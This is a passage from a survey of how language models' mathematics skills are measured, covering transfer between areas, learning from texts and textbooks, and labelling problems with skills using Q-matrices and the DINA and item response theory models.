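Five models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, were trained on 450 worked solutions from one set, in three runs with different random seeds. Same-approach training led by 10.8 points on average, and by 8.2 to 16.2 points for individual models. It led in all 20 combinations of model and target.

Scores were often low. On combinatorics with invariants, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.8% to 25.7% after same-approach training and to 6.4% after same-topic training. Qwen3-4B, the strongest model before training, gained 9.9 points on average after same-approach training and lost 6.3 after same-topic training.

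Most of the runs adjusted only a small set of added weights. When Goudarzi and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the average lead across four models was similar, at 11.1 points against 12.0 in matching runs with the first technique. The fifth model, Mistral, did not train properly. The lead grew with the number of examples, from 7.5 points with 150 to 11.4 with 450, although these figures come from a single seed.

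A second experiment used 800 problems and crossed number theory and geometry with two other approaches. The complement approach counts the unwanted cases and subtracts them from the total. The pigeonhole approach relies on the fact that if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two. Same-approach training again did better in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 14.3 points. Number theory and geometry are further apart than probability and combinatorics, so this experiment is better evidence for transfer between areas. In this experiment, the same-topic problems were also much closer to the targets in wording.

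Most of that lead came from the pigeonhole targets, where it averaged about 25 points, compared with less than 4 for the complement targets. This difference could mean that the pigeonhole approach transfers better, but it would also arise if sharing an approach added about 14 points on every target and the pigeonhole sets were better training material by about 10 points. The rotation removes differences in training set quality from the overall average but not from the results for single targets.

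The way Goudarzi and colleagues made the problems also limits the conclusions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the problems and then solved each one eight more times without being told which approach to use. Three other models labelled the approach each solution used, and a problem stayed in the set only if all three agreed on the label. The set therefore contains problems for which a language model finds the intended approach unprompted, and leaves out awkward or ambiguous ones. People checked the answers to 50 of the 2,000 problems in the main experiment and found no errors, but the error rate could be as high as about 7%.

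The experiment also barely tests whether a model can notice when an approach applies. A model that has just trained on 450 problems about invariants can try an invariant on everything, and this works because every problem in the target set was chosen to suit one. Training on a mixture of approaches would force the model to choose between them. The experiment scores only final answers, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the practised approach.

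For skill taxonomies, the experiment is mainly useful as evidence for labelling problems by method. The approach labels were much better than the topic labels at predicting which training would help. But the experiment compares training sets for small models, and doesn't measure how good a finished model, such as GPT-5-thinking, is at transfer.

### Keeping the hypotheses in translation

A translation can go wrong even when every word has a sensible counterpart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Without Morphisms*, studied what happens to a result's hypotheses when models restate it in the language of another area. (They are a different group from the one that broke problems into steps.)

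One of their examples involves vector spaces and modules. In a vector space we can add vectors and multiply them by numbers from a field, a system such as the real numbers in which we can divide by anything except zero. A module is defined the same way, except that its numbers may come from a ring, such as the integers, where division often isn't possible. Every vector space has a basis, a set of vectors from which we can build each vector in exactly one way. Replacing "vector space" with "module" gives the false claim that every module has a basis. The correct translation is that every module over a field has a basis. The original statement didn't need to mention the field because it is part of the definition of "vector space".

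Sometimes the same replacement does no harm. If applying a linear map twice has the same effect as applying it once, the map splits a vector space into two parts, the vectors it sends to zero and the vectors it produces. The same is true for modules over any ring. Whether a translator can leave out the condition therefore depends on the particular result.

Wang and colleagues asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to translate statements in both directions between three pairs of subjects: vector spaces and modules, probability and measure theory, and set theory and category theory. Language models judged whether each translation covered the same objects as the original, and their judgements closely matched an expert's on a sample of 60.

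| Direction | Same objects | More objects | Fewer objects | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the more general area | 36.5% | 60.6% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| To the more specific area | 70.7% | 0.3% | 28.3% | 0.6% |

Translations into the more general area covered too many objects in 46.7% of cases for Claude Opus 5, the lowest share, and 73.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, the highest, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. The share rose to 93.3% when three of the models translated 25 statements that mathematicians had written for the online encyclopedia ProofWiki. Only 3 of 72 translations stated the missing condition.

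These percentages overstate the number of mathematical errors, because a broader statement may still be true. A request to restate a result in the language of modules could also reasonably be read as a request to generalise it. Cases in which leaving out the condition makes the statement false are more telling. Claude Opus 5 translated a separate set of 45 statements that included 12 such cases, and it kept the original scope in six of them. When leaving out the condition made no difference, it never kept the scope. This suggests that whether the result remains true has some effect on the model's translations, but failure in half of the harmful cases would be serious for anyone who relied on them.

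With a basic prompt, Claude Opus 5 stated the condition in 8 of the 37 translations that needed it, compared with 33 when Wang and colleagues asked for every hypothesis needed to make the statement equally strong. They don't regard this instruction as a remedy, because the model also kept the condition more often when translating in the other direction, where it is redundant (25 of 37 times, up from 19). But a redundant condition is harmless to someone who wants to use a theorem, whereas a missing one can make the theorem false. The instruction therefore looks useful for transfer, although this test involved one model and one translation of each statement in each direction.

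The study covers only the translation of statements. A model that leaves out a condition when restating a theorem might still detect the omission when it tries to prove or use the result.

### What a transfer score needs

Designers could find out where transfer fails by giving a model several versions of the same problem, each in a separate conversation. The table shows how this might work for the set A.

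| Version | What the solver still has to do |
|---|---|
| No hint | Notice, translate and carry out |
| A hint to use probability | Translate and carry out |
| The hint, and an explanation of how digits become coin tosses | Carry out |
| The finished construction with moves of 1/√n, and the question of whether it still works | Check the hypothesis |

Over many such problems, the difference between scores on the first two versions would show how often models fail to notice a useful method. Graders would have to record which method each solution used, because a solver with no hint may build the set using only measure theory. Alternatively, designers could choose problems for which the area's usual methods are known to fail or take far too long.

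Evaluators should also compare the score with the model's performance in the method's home area. A model that can't handle random sums in an ordinary probability problem lacks the method, so its failure on the set A is little evidence about transfer. If a model handles them well in probability but not in measure theory, it is more likely to have trouble transferring the method.

The hardest requirement is to show that the model did not learn the method as part of the target area. For example, combinatorics textbooks in the training data may already use probability. The experiments with matched training sets control only the last stage of training. Earlier training had already included large amounts of mathematics, which is probably why one of the models could solve 42 of OMEGA's 100 transformative problems before that stage.

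A low score before training doesn't prove that a method is new to a model, either. Goudarzi and colleagues point out that such scores also depend on the prompt's format and on how the evaluator extracts the answer. Llama-3-8B's rise from 0.8% to 25.7% may partly reflect knowledge that it already had but could not express in the required form.

Direct evidence would have to come from the training text. For an open series such as OLMo, researchers can search this text for uses of the method in the target area. A keyword search would miss the same idea in different notation, so somebody would also have to read the likely matches. Researchers could instead remove every such use from the text and train a model from scratch on the rest, but this is affordable only for small models. Explaining the method in the prompt would avoid the problem, but the item would then test learning from reading.

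For a large model with unpublished training text, the best evidence of transfer would be solving a problem that requires a link between two areas discovered after the text was collected. Such links are rare, and each becomes less useful as a test once newer models have trained on papers that describe it.

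## Testing whether a model learns mathematics by reading

To test learning from reading, an item can explain an unfamiliar method in the prompt. But a model may answer questions about the text by recalling it, or similar texts, from training. A reading test should distinguish such recall from understanding the text in the prompt, and from using it to solve a problem that the text doesn't solve, which is harder still.

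A model can also learn from a text either by reading it in the prompt or by being trained on it. A text in the prompt helps only during that conversation, because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Further training on the text changes the weights, so a tester can then ask questions without supplying the text. A model may be good at one kind of learning and poor at the other, so each needs its own test.

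### What understanding a proof includes

*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2012) describes what it means to understand a written proof. These education researchers started from an earlier model for school geometry, which covered the meaning of statements, their logical status and how each follows from others. They added four kinds of understanding that concern the proof as a whole: its main ideas, components, methods and relation to examples.

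They illustrate the model with a proof from number theory that introduces the word "triadic". Here is a short proof of that kind. Call a whole number triadic if it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and suppose there are only finitely many triadic primes, p₁ to pₙ. Let M = 4p₁p₂…pₙ − 1, which is triadic. Its prime factors are odd, so each leaves remainder 1 or 3. They can't all leave remainder 1, because the product of such numbers also leaves remainder 1. M therefore has a triadic prime factor, which must be one of p₁ to pₙ. This prime divides both M and M + 1, which is impossible, so there are infinitely many triadic primes.

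The table gives a question for each kind of understanding.

| Kind of understanding | Question about the proof |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | Is 27 triadic? |
| Logical status of statements | Does the proof establish that there are finitely many triadic primes, or only suppose it? |
| Links between statements | Why must M have a triadic prime factor? |
| Main ideas | How would you summarise the proof in two sentences? |
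| Components | Which steps show that M has a triadic prime factor, and where does the proof use this? |
| Methods | Can you show in the same way that infinitely many primes leave remainder 2 when divided by 3? |
| Relation to examples | What does the argument produce if the list of primes is 3, 7 and 11? |

In the last question, M is 923, or 13 × 71, and 71 is a triadic prime that was not on the list.

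The question about methods also tests transfer, although the new problem is in the same area. The method works for remainder 2 on division by 3, with M = 3p₁p₂…pₙ − 1. It fails for remainder 4 on division by 5, because a number can leave remainder 4 when none of its prime factors does. For example, 14 leaves remainder 4, but its prime factors, 2 and 7, both leave remainder 2. A comprehension score that includes such questions overlaps with a transfer score, so a taxonomy that lists both skills needs a rule for classifying these questions.

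Students can answer some comprehension questions by matching symbols. To prevent this, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest giving the reader a poor choice of M and asking why the proof would then fail. In the proof above, one poor choice is M = 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 3. If the list is 3 and 7, M is 87, or 3 × 29, and its only triadic prime factor, 3, is already on the list. Such questions also suit language models, which may have seen many copies of a well-known proof but few explanations of why an altered version fails.

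The seven kinds of understanding may not need seven scores. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, asked people to summarise a proof they had in front of them, and had judges compare the summaries two at a time. The thesis argues that proof comprehension in early undergraduate mathematics is a single dimension. If so, one good task could rank students about as well as seven. The same may not hold for language models, which might write a fluent summary of a proof and still miss a faulty step.

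### GAUSS's reading items

GAUSS has three items on learning new knowledge. Each tells the model that it is reading a particular research paper on random curves and asks questions about a concept from it. The prompts in the appendix contain no text from the papers. If GPT-5-thinking saw only these prompts, its two passes on "reading advanced materials" show what it could recall or work out from the title.

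The published answers raise a second problem. The first item is about the Loewner energy and the Loewner potential. The energy measures how far a single curve departs from an ideal path, and the potential extends this idea to several curves. One question is how the two are related. GPT-5-thinking wrote that the energy is half the difference between the potential and its smallest possible value.

This contradicts the model's own definition of the potential. For a single curve, that definition makes the potential one-twelfth of the energy plus a constant, so the energy must be 12 times the difference. The answer is wrong by a factor of 24. The grader gave the model 3 out of 3, including the rubric's point for explaining this relation.

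The grader couldn't have found the mistake by checking the reference solution, which matches the model's answer almost word for word and contains the same mistake. In the second item, the model's answer and the reference solution also share an error, giving a term in a differential equation the coefficient h when it should be −2h. The model scored 4 out of 4. Zhang and colleagues count any answer that loses a point as a failure, so a strict grader would have failed the model on the first item and perhaps the second, lowering its reading score from 100% to 50% or 0%.

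The third item tests self-directed learning, and the missing text may be why GPT-5-thinking did not pass. The item asks the model to extend a definition to curves that grow towards a point inside a region. The definition requires a family of probability laws to be compatible, which means that we get the law for curves in a small neighbourhood by taking the law for a larger one and cutting each curve off where it leaves the small neighbourhood. GPT-5-thinking had stated this condition correctly in the second reading item, but here it gave a different one, based on growing one curve at a time, and lost a point. An excerpt, which GAUSS's design principle calls for, would have shown the model which condition to extend.

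### Asking the same questions without the text

A tester can separate reading from memory by asking each question twice, in separate conversations, once with the text and once without it. Suppose a model gets a share w of the questions right with the text and a share o without it. The difference w − o is the gain from the text. This gain is bound to be small if the model already knows most of the answers, so it is also useful to calculate

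g = (w − o) / (1 − o),

the gain as a share of the room for improvement. A rise from 60% to 80% and a rise from 0% to 50% both give g = 0.5.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, used this control in CL-bench, a benchmark released in February 2026. It has 500 texts, which they call contexts, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Specialists wrote some texts by inventing material, such as the laws of a fictional country, and others by altering real material, for example by changing a mathematical definition. The rest use new or obscure material that was unlikely to be in models' training data. Each text and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare.

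GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models at launch, solved 23.7% of the tasks. When Dou and colleagues removed the texts from a random sample of 1,000 tasks, it solved 0.9%. The gain from reading is therefore 22.8 points (g = 0.23). Memory explains almost none of the score, so this result is much better evidence of reading than GAUSS provides.

However, a low score without the text doesn't show that the model had to learn anything difficult, because the text may only supply data. One CL-bench task provides a table of an electron's positions and asks for the angle at which the electron entered a magnetic field. The model can't answer without the table, but the physics is standard. The control shows that the model needed information in the text, but only the design of the task can show whether it also needed to learn a new idea.

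Altered definitions are especially useful for this purpose. Suppose a text redefines "prime" to mean a whole number with exactly three divisors. A model that relies on memory will call 7 prime and 9 not prime, while a model that follows the text will say the opposite. A wrong answer therefore shows that the model relied on memory, whereas a wrong answer about an invented word usually doesn't show what the model did.

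A model can also fail a CL-bench task for reasons other than poor reading. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion in its rubric, and rubrics have 16.6 criteria on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about 43% of tasks with that many criteria. On the electron task, GPT-5.2 calculated the right angle but failed because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or state the units of the positions. Dou and colleagues found formatting errors in 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures. Ignoring something in the text (55.3%) and misusing it (61.5%) were more common, and many failures involved more than one kind of error.

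### New mathematical rules in CL-bench

Mathematics appears in CL-bench mainly under "rule system application", where a text sets out a formal system and the model has to work within it, such as by constructing proofs. Dou and colleagues report that most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on mathematical formalisms, which were among the harder types of text, and less than 12% in a longer comparison that includes models with their reasoning reduced or switched off. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, which belong to the same category.

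These figures don't show that mathematics is harder to learn from a text than law. A proof task may be difficult even for someone who fully understands the rules, while many of the legal tasks require finding and applying an explicit provision. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could add easy questions about each formal system, such as whether a given expression follows its rules. A model that answers these but can't construct the proofs understands the rules but lacks the skill to use them.

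Models also solved fewer tasks when the texts were longer. Most solved about 25–35% of tasks with texts under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 5–10% of those with texts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest texts, solving 16.2% of tasks. Tests that use short invented rule systems may therefore overestimate how well a model would learn from a long research paper.

The launch scores are now mainly a baseline, since all ten models date from 2025 and developers have since released several stronger generations. Epoch AI tracks newer results from the benchmark's public leaderboard and divides them into the four main categories. One of these categories combines mathematical formalisms with game rules, programming languages, regulations and technical standards, so its score can rise without any progress in mathematics.

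### What a textbook adds

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the no-text control to real mathematics textbooks. They collected 5,183 exercises from 158 undergraduate and graduate books and removed the solutions from the copies the model could see. The model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, could open a book's table of contents, search for keywords and read whole sections while working on a proof. Another model compared the proof with the withheld solution.

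At first, the model did worse with access to the book, proving 51.5% of the 626 test exercises compared with 55.7% without it. When a keyword search chose relevant sections and put them in the prompt in advance, accuracy rose to 62.2%. The model could learn something from pages it was given but was poor at finding the right ones while solving a problem. A test that makes models search for their reading combines the ability to find relevant text and the ability to learn from it in one score.

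Kong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to study the books as it worked. The table shows its accuracy before and after training.

| Material available in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise's own textbook | 51.5% | 79.5% |
| No book | 55.7% | 71.7% |
| Another book on the same subject | 49.6% | 75.2% |
| The textbook without nine sections around the source of the exercise | 49.0% | 74.6% |
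| The textbook without nine other sections | 53.0% | 79.8% |

Accuracy with the book rose by 28 points, but accuracy without it also rose by 16, which reflects better proof writing in general. The other 12 points come from a change in the book's effect, which went from lowering accuracy by 4.2 points to raising it by 7.8. Without the test that withheld the book, all 28 points might have looked like progress in learning from reading.

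The last three rows help explain the 7.8-point gain. Removing the most relevant sections lowers the trained model's score by 4.9 points, while removing nine others doesn't lower it, so the model does use the specific content of the book. But even with the wrong book, it scores 3.5 points higher than with no book, perhaps because books on the same subject share much of their material.

The gain of 7.8 points is a slightly larger share of the room for improvement than the 22.8-point gain on CL-bench (g = 0.28 against 0.23). The two tests differ in too many ways to rank the models, but the comparison shows why a raw gain can mislead when a model already knows much of the subject.

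### Familiar mathematics in unfamiliar definitions

A tester can also keep the mathematics the same and change only the definitions the model has to read. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. Tao uses his own definitions to build much of the subject from scratch, including the natural numbers. *TAOBENCH* supplies the definitions needed to state each exercise, and includes a second version of the exercise in the standard definitions of Mathlib, on which most theorem-proving models train.

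The table shows the share of exercises that each model proved in at least one of its attempts. For the column headed "Tao's definitions removed", the model received each exercise in Tao's terms without the accompanying definitions.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions supplied | Tao's definitions removed | Standard definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 30.7% | 72.7% |
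| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 27.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 29.3% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no written reasoning | 128 | 38.0% | 27.3% | 54.7% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | – | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | – | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | – | 70.0% |

For the specialised provers in the first five rows, the average gap between the two versions is 26 percentage points. The gap is much larger when there is more to read. On the 35 exercises that need no special definitions, the provers averaged 67% on Tao's version and 68% on the standard one. On the 34 that need ten or more, they averaged 6% on Tao's version and 53% on the standard one.

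Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap to trouble with unfamiliar definitions. They rule out task difficulty as the cause because the two exercises in each pair are mathematically equivalent. But equivalent statements can need proofs of very different lengths. One exercise is to prove backwards induction: if a property passes from each number to the one before it, and holds for n, then it holds for every number up to n. In the standard version, Mathlib's existing facts about addition and order make the proof short. In Tao's version, the model gets new definitions of both and has to prove the basic facts again. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts on the standard version and in none on Tao's.

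A human reader of the textbook would reach this exercise with the earlier results already proved, but the models received little more than they needed to understand the statement. A fairer test of reading would also supply the earlier results, so that the models had similar help with both versions. This would probably narrow the 26-point gap.

Removing Tao's definitions provides a no-text control, which shows that much of the score with the definitions doesn't depend on reading them. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 74 exercises with the definitions and 46 without. Many of those 46 needed no special definitions or only ones close to Mathlib's, and the models sometimes used Mathlib to avoid the main difficulty. Every prover tested did better with the definitions, although Taylor and colleagues suggest that supplying definitions can do harm.

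The change in definitions hurt general-purpose models less. In Tao's definitions, GPT-5.1 proved 78 exercises with 8 attempts, while the specialised prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 74 with 128 attempts. In the standard definitions, GPT-5.1 proved 97 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 109, with the same numbers of attempts. A ranking based only on standard definitions would therefore favour the specialised prover, which could mislead a mathematician whose work starts from new definitions.

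### Questions made from research papers

Textbooks cover old mathematics, so a model may already know the material. New research papers are less likely to be in its training text, but their results rarely make good test questions without changes. A typical lemma, a minor result used to prove a larger one, relies on symbols and assumptions from earlier pages. In the proof about primes, a reader cannot understand "M has a triadic prime factor" without the definitions of M and "triadic".

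LemmaBench, from 2026, takes lemmas from recent papers and adds the definitions and assumptions a model needs to try to prove them. Rewritten this way, the example becomes: "Let m be a positive whole number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Prove that m has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4." This version omits the formula for M, which the lemma doesn't need.

RealMath, from 2025, also starts with research papers but looks for results with a definite answer that is easy to check. For instance, the theorem that a tree with n vertices has n − 1 edges would become a question about how many edges such a tree has. The question has to define a tree as a connected network without loops, or it tests whether the model knows the term. Checking an answer is much easier than checking a proof, but a model can guess n − 1 from a few small trees without being able to prove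 it.

Rewriting can introduce errors. If someone leaves out an assumption from an earlier page, the lemma may become false, and a model should not be faulted for failing to prove it. Language models are prone to leaving out assumptions, as seen in the experiments on translating theorems between areas. Someone should compare each question with the whole paper, especially when a model did the rewriting.

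Self-contained questions test only a small part of learning from a paper. They give the model the definitions but leave out the examples, earlier lemmas and proof techniques from which a human reader would learn. Evaluators could measure how much this material helps by asking each question with no definitions, with the definitions alone, and with both the definitions and the preceding pages of the paper. If accuracy rose when the definitions were added, that would show that the model used them. A further rise with the preceding pages would show that it had learned from the author's exposition, provided those pages don't contain the answer.

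### Learning from textbooks by further training

All these tests leave the model's weights unchanged or, in the experiment by Kong and colleagues, train the model to study books that it can still consult during the test. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model could work through textbooks in advance and then solve problems without them. It covers physics, but its design would suit mathematics. The study material was 11 textbooks. One test set had 88 hard exercises that the researchers had removed from these books, and the other had 90 olympiad problems.

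The table shows results for the small model Qwen3-8B. A problem counts as solved if the model gets every part right in at least one of eight attempts.

| Method | Material used | Textbook exercises | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | None | 17.1% | 0% |
| R-Zero | None | 29.6% | 4.1% |
| GRPO | Exercises with answers | 28.4% | 4.1% |
| GEPA | Exercises with answers | 34.9% | 7.0% |

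R-Zero and GRPO train the model's weights, while GEPA leaves them unchanged and improves the instructions in the prompt. With GEPA, the model roughly doubled its score on textbook exercises but solved few olympiad problems, so most of the gain did not carry over to harder problems.

R-Zero trains the model on problems it generates itself, without the textbooks, so it serves as a no-text control. It did about as well as GRPO on both test sets. Even GEPA's 5.3-point lead on the textbook exercises is smaller than the standard deviation of R-Zero's scores across repeated tests (5.9 points). The books may therefore have contributed little to any of these gains. The zero in the first row is partly artificial, because Chen and colleagues chose olympiad problems that the model had failed eight times. With another eight attempts, it might have solved a few by chance.

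They also tested the model with help in the prompt. A stronger model used textbook passages to write guidance for each olympiad problem. Qwen3-8B solved all 90 problems with this guidance, but that was guaranteed because they had kept only the problems it could solve this way. When a different model wrote new guidance for the same problems, Qwen3-8B solved 62%, which is a fairer figure and still far above 7%.

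Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods convert only a small part of the textbooks' content into ability. The comparison probably exaggerates the shortfall, because models with access to the solutions wrote the guidance, which specified the ideas Qwen3-8B should use and their order. Choosing the right idea is a large part of solving an olympiad problem, and a textbook doesn't do it for the reader. Putting the relevant passages in the prompt without guidance would better measure how much the model can learn from the books.

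## Linking problems to skills and estimating a skill profile

A model that understands a new definition can still fail a question about it because it miscalculates or can't write a proof. Test designers record which skills each problem requires in a Q-matrix, which has a row for each problem and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the problem requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. In the example below, the solver receives a text that defines "triadic" as before (remainder 3 on division by 4).

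| Problem | Reading a definition | Calculating | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Work out 27 × 41. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Is 27 × 41 triadic? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Prove that the product of two triadic numbers is never triadic. | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The product in problem 2 is 1,107, which leaves remainder 3, so the answer is yes. In problem 3, the product leaves the same remainder as 3 × 3 = 9, so the remainder is 1.

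### What a wrong answer reveals

If a model gets problem 2 wrong, it may have misread the definition or multiplied badly, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") describes how the chance of a right answer depends on the solver's skills. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, credit it to a 2001 paper by Junker and Sijtsma. DINA assumes that a solver either has a skill or lacks it. A solver with every skill the problem requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A solver missing any of those skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

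The table applies DINA to problem 2 with s = 0.1 and g = 0.05. The last two columns assume that the four kinds of solver were equally common to begin with.

| Solver's skills | Chance of a right answer | Probability after a wrong answer | Probability if the solver also got problem 1 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and calculating | 90% | 3% | 9% |
| Reading only | 5% | 32% | 5% |
| Calculating only | 5% | 32% | 82% |
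| Neither | 5% | 32% | 5% |

A wrong answer almost certainly means that the solver lacks at least one skill, but the three explanations remain equally likely. Under GAUSS's plan to divide the weight of such a problem among its skills, a wrong answer would lower the scores for both skills, even if the model lacks only one of them.

Problem 1 helps show which skill is missing because it tests only calculating. If the solver gets it right, the missing skill is probably reading. If the solver also gets it wrong, calculating is very likely missing (95%), but the chance that reading is missing too is 52%, barely above the initial 50%. A test therefore needs some items that require only one skill or that combine the skills differently.

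Real data are much noisier than this example. Liu and colleagues fitted DINA to the answers that 2,765 language models gave to 903 hard problems from the MATH benchmark. The average guess rate was 0.15, and the slip rate was about 0.5. With those values, a solver who gets problem 2 wrong still has a 16% chance of having both skills, compared with 3% in the example. Such a high slip rate suggests that the problems require something the skill labels leave out.

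### Skills that make up for each other

Item response theory replaces having or lacking a skill with a continuous scale. In its basic form, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the solver's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

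Multidimensional item response theory gives each solver several abilities. For a problem that requires two skills, a common formula is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))),

where d is the overall difficulty. A 0 in the Q-matrix removes that skill's term. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 and d is 0, a solver with abilities 0 and 0 has a 50% chance, and so does one with abilities 2 and −2. Strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other, which DINA doesn't allow.

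Neither assumption suits every problem, and *SkillEval* gives a non-mathematical example for each. A puzzle about people trading books required two skills, tracking events and tracking objects. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 22–33% for models with one and 10% for models with neither. A writing task was also labelled with two skills, word-count limits and Urdu dialogue, but models with only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time, slightly more often than models with both (93%).

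### Solutions that avoid the labelled skill

A solver can also answer problem 2 without multiplying 27 by 41. The remainders of 27 and 41 are 3 and 1, and their product is 3, so 27 × 41 is triadic. Under DINA, this right answer counts either as a lucky guess or as evidence of a calculating skill that the solver may not have. If many solvers know the shortcut, the estimated guess rate rises. An unusually high guess rate is therefore a sign that a problem may have another solution, although it doesn't show what that solution is.

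The same thing happens with school arithmetic. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) discusses the problem 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. In the intended solution, the student borrows 1 from the first 4 to get 3 16/12 − 2 7/12 = 1 9/12, then simplifies this to 1 3/4. The expert Q-matrix therefore lists borrowing as a skill for this problem. But a student who writes both numbers as improper fractions gets 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12 = 1 3/4 without borrowing.

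Designers could give a problem several rows in the Q-matrix, one for each solution, and assume that a solver with all the skills in at least one row can solve it. This works only if they can foresee the solutions. Alternatively, they can require a particular method in the prompt, as GAUSS does with its hint to use probability, and have graders check that the answer uses it.

Labels can also change when the labeller is given a solution. *SkillEval* had a language model list the skills needed for 2,470 problems, once from the question alone and once with a reference solution. The two lists' wording overlapped by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, while lists from two runs without solutions overlapped by 0.73. Another language model's judgements favoured neither kind of list overall, so the solutions changed the labels without clearly improving them.

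### Labels from experts and from language models

Experts have traditionally labelled problems with skills. They work slowly and seldom record their reasons, but they can be thorough. In *MathFish*, Lucy, August and colleagues (2024) collected about 9,900 school problems that publishers had labelled with 385 skills and concepts from American curriculum standards. Six teachers reviewed 136 cases in which a publisher had listed one standard but not a similar one, and they thought the unlisted standard belonged in only three.

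Lucy and colleagues then asked language models whether a given problem matched a given standard. The models were fairly good at rejecting standards from a different topic and grade, but did worse as the wrong standard got closer to the right one. One problem, for instance, gives the weight of one marshmallow as 7.2 grams and asks for the weight of ten. It matches a standard about place value in decimals but not a very similar one about place value in whole numbers. The best model, GPT-4-Turbo, fell short of the experts, and when it judged problems written by language models, it accepted more of them than teachers did.

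These models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better. But a reviewer who looks only for obviously wrong labels will miss the errors that models are most likely to make, which are labels that are close to the correct one. In mathematics beyond school, "generalising from examples" and "reasoning from axioms" may be just as easy to confuse.

Zhang and colleagues had four more recent models write a Q-matrix for 11 fraction problems and four skills. When the models wrote the matrix directly, its average overlap with the experts' version was 0.877, or about five disagreements in 44 entries. When the models first solved each problem and labelled every step with the skill it used, the overlap fell to 0.809 and the results varied more between runs. The labelled steps let a reviewer see whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from a different solution. But they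 describe how the labelling model solved the problem, and the model under test may solve it differently.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that an expert matrix is itself a judgement. Matrices that agreed with it equally well differed in how well they fitted the answers of 536 students. The paper cites a 2026 study by Kim in which asking the same model for a new Q-matrix changed many test-takers' skill profiles, and a majority vote over several runs didn't remove the problem.

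Researchers with thousands of items to label usually have a language model label them and people check a sample. In *Beyond Scores*, experts checked 10% of the labels. This kind of check is least informative about rare skills. MATH-500 has two items labelled as abstraction, and a random 10% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The checks also didn't lead anyone to correct the implausible count of zero items for carrying out procedures.

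*SkillEval* reports a more informative check, in which three engineers judged 780 skill-question pairs covering all 100 of its skills. By majority vote, they accepted 83.6% of the pairs, so roughly one label in six was wrong. They judged only whether the assigned skills were necessary, not whether any were missing.

Some of the errors come from merging similar skills. *SkillEval* grouped 13,276 skill descriptions into 100 clusters by their wording. One cluster, named "Quadratic Formula", has 451 items. One of its published examples asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a is between −6 and −2 and b is between 3 and 5. The fraction equals 1 + b/a, so its greatest value is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2, and the problem involves no quadratic. The engineers saw revised names, which may have matched the items better.

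### Labels corrected from the answers

Another approach is to treat the labels as a first guess and correct them using the models' answers. If models that are good at solving equations tend to succeed on a problem, and others tend to fail, the problem probably requires that skill, whatever its label.

Liu and colleagues had a language model turn the text of each problem and its solution into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar lists. They grouped the problems into 28 clusters and treated each cluster as a skill. They then estimated the labels, the models' skills, and the slip and guess rates together, assuming that each entry in the initial Q-matrix had a 90% chance of being correct.

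Some of the corrections make sense. One problem asks for the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its first label was for finding the range of a function. The method added a label for solving equations, which the solver must do to find where the distance is smallest.

Another correction is doubtful. The problem is to find all possible values of a + b, given that a and b are real and that x² + ax + b = 0 and ax² + bx + 1 = 0 have a common root. Multiplying the first equation by x and subtracting the second gives x³ = 1. If the common root is 1, then a + b = −1. If it is one of the two complex roots, then a = b = 1 and a + b = 2.

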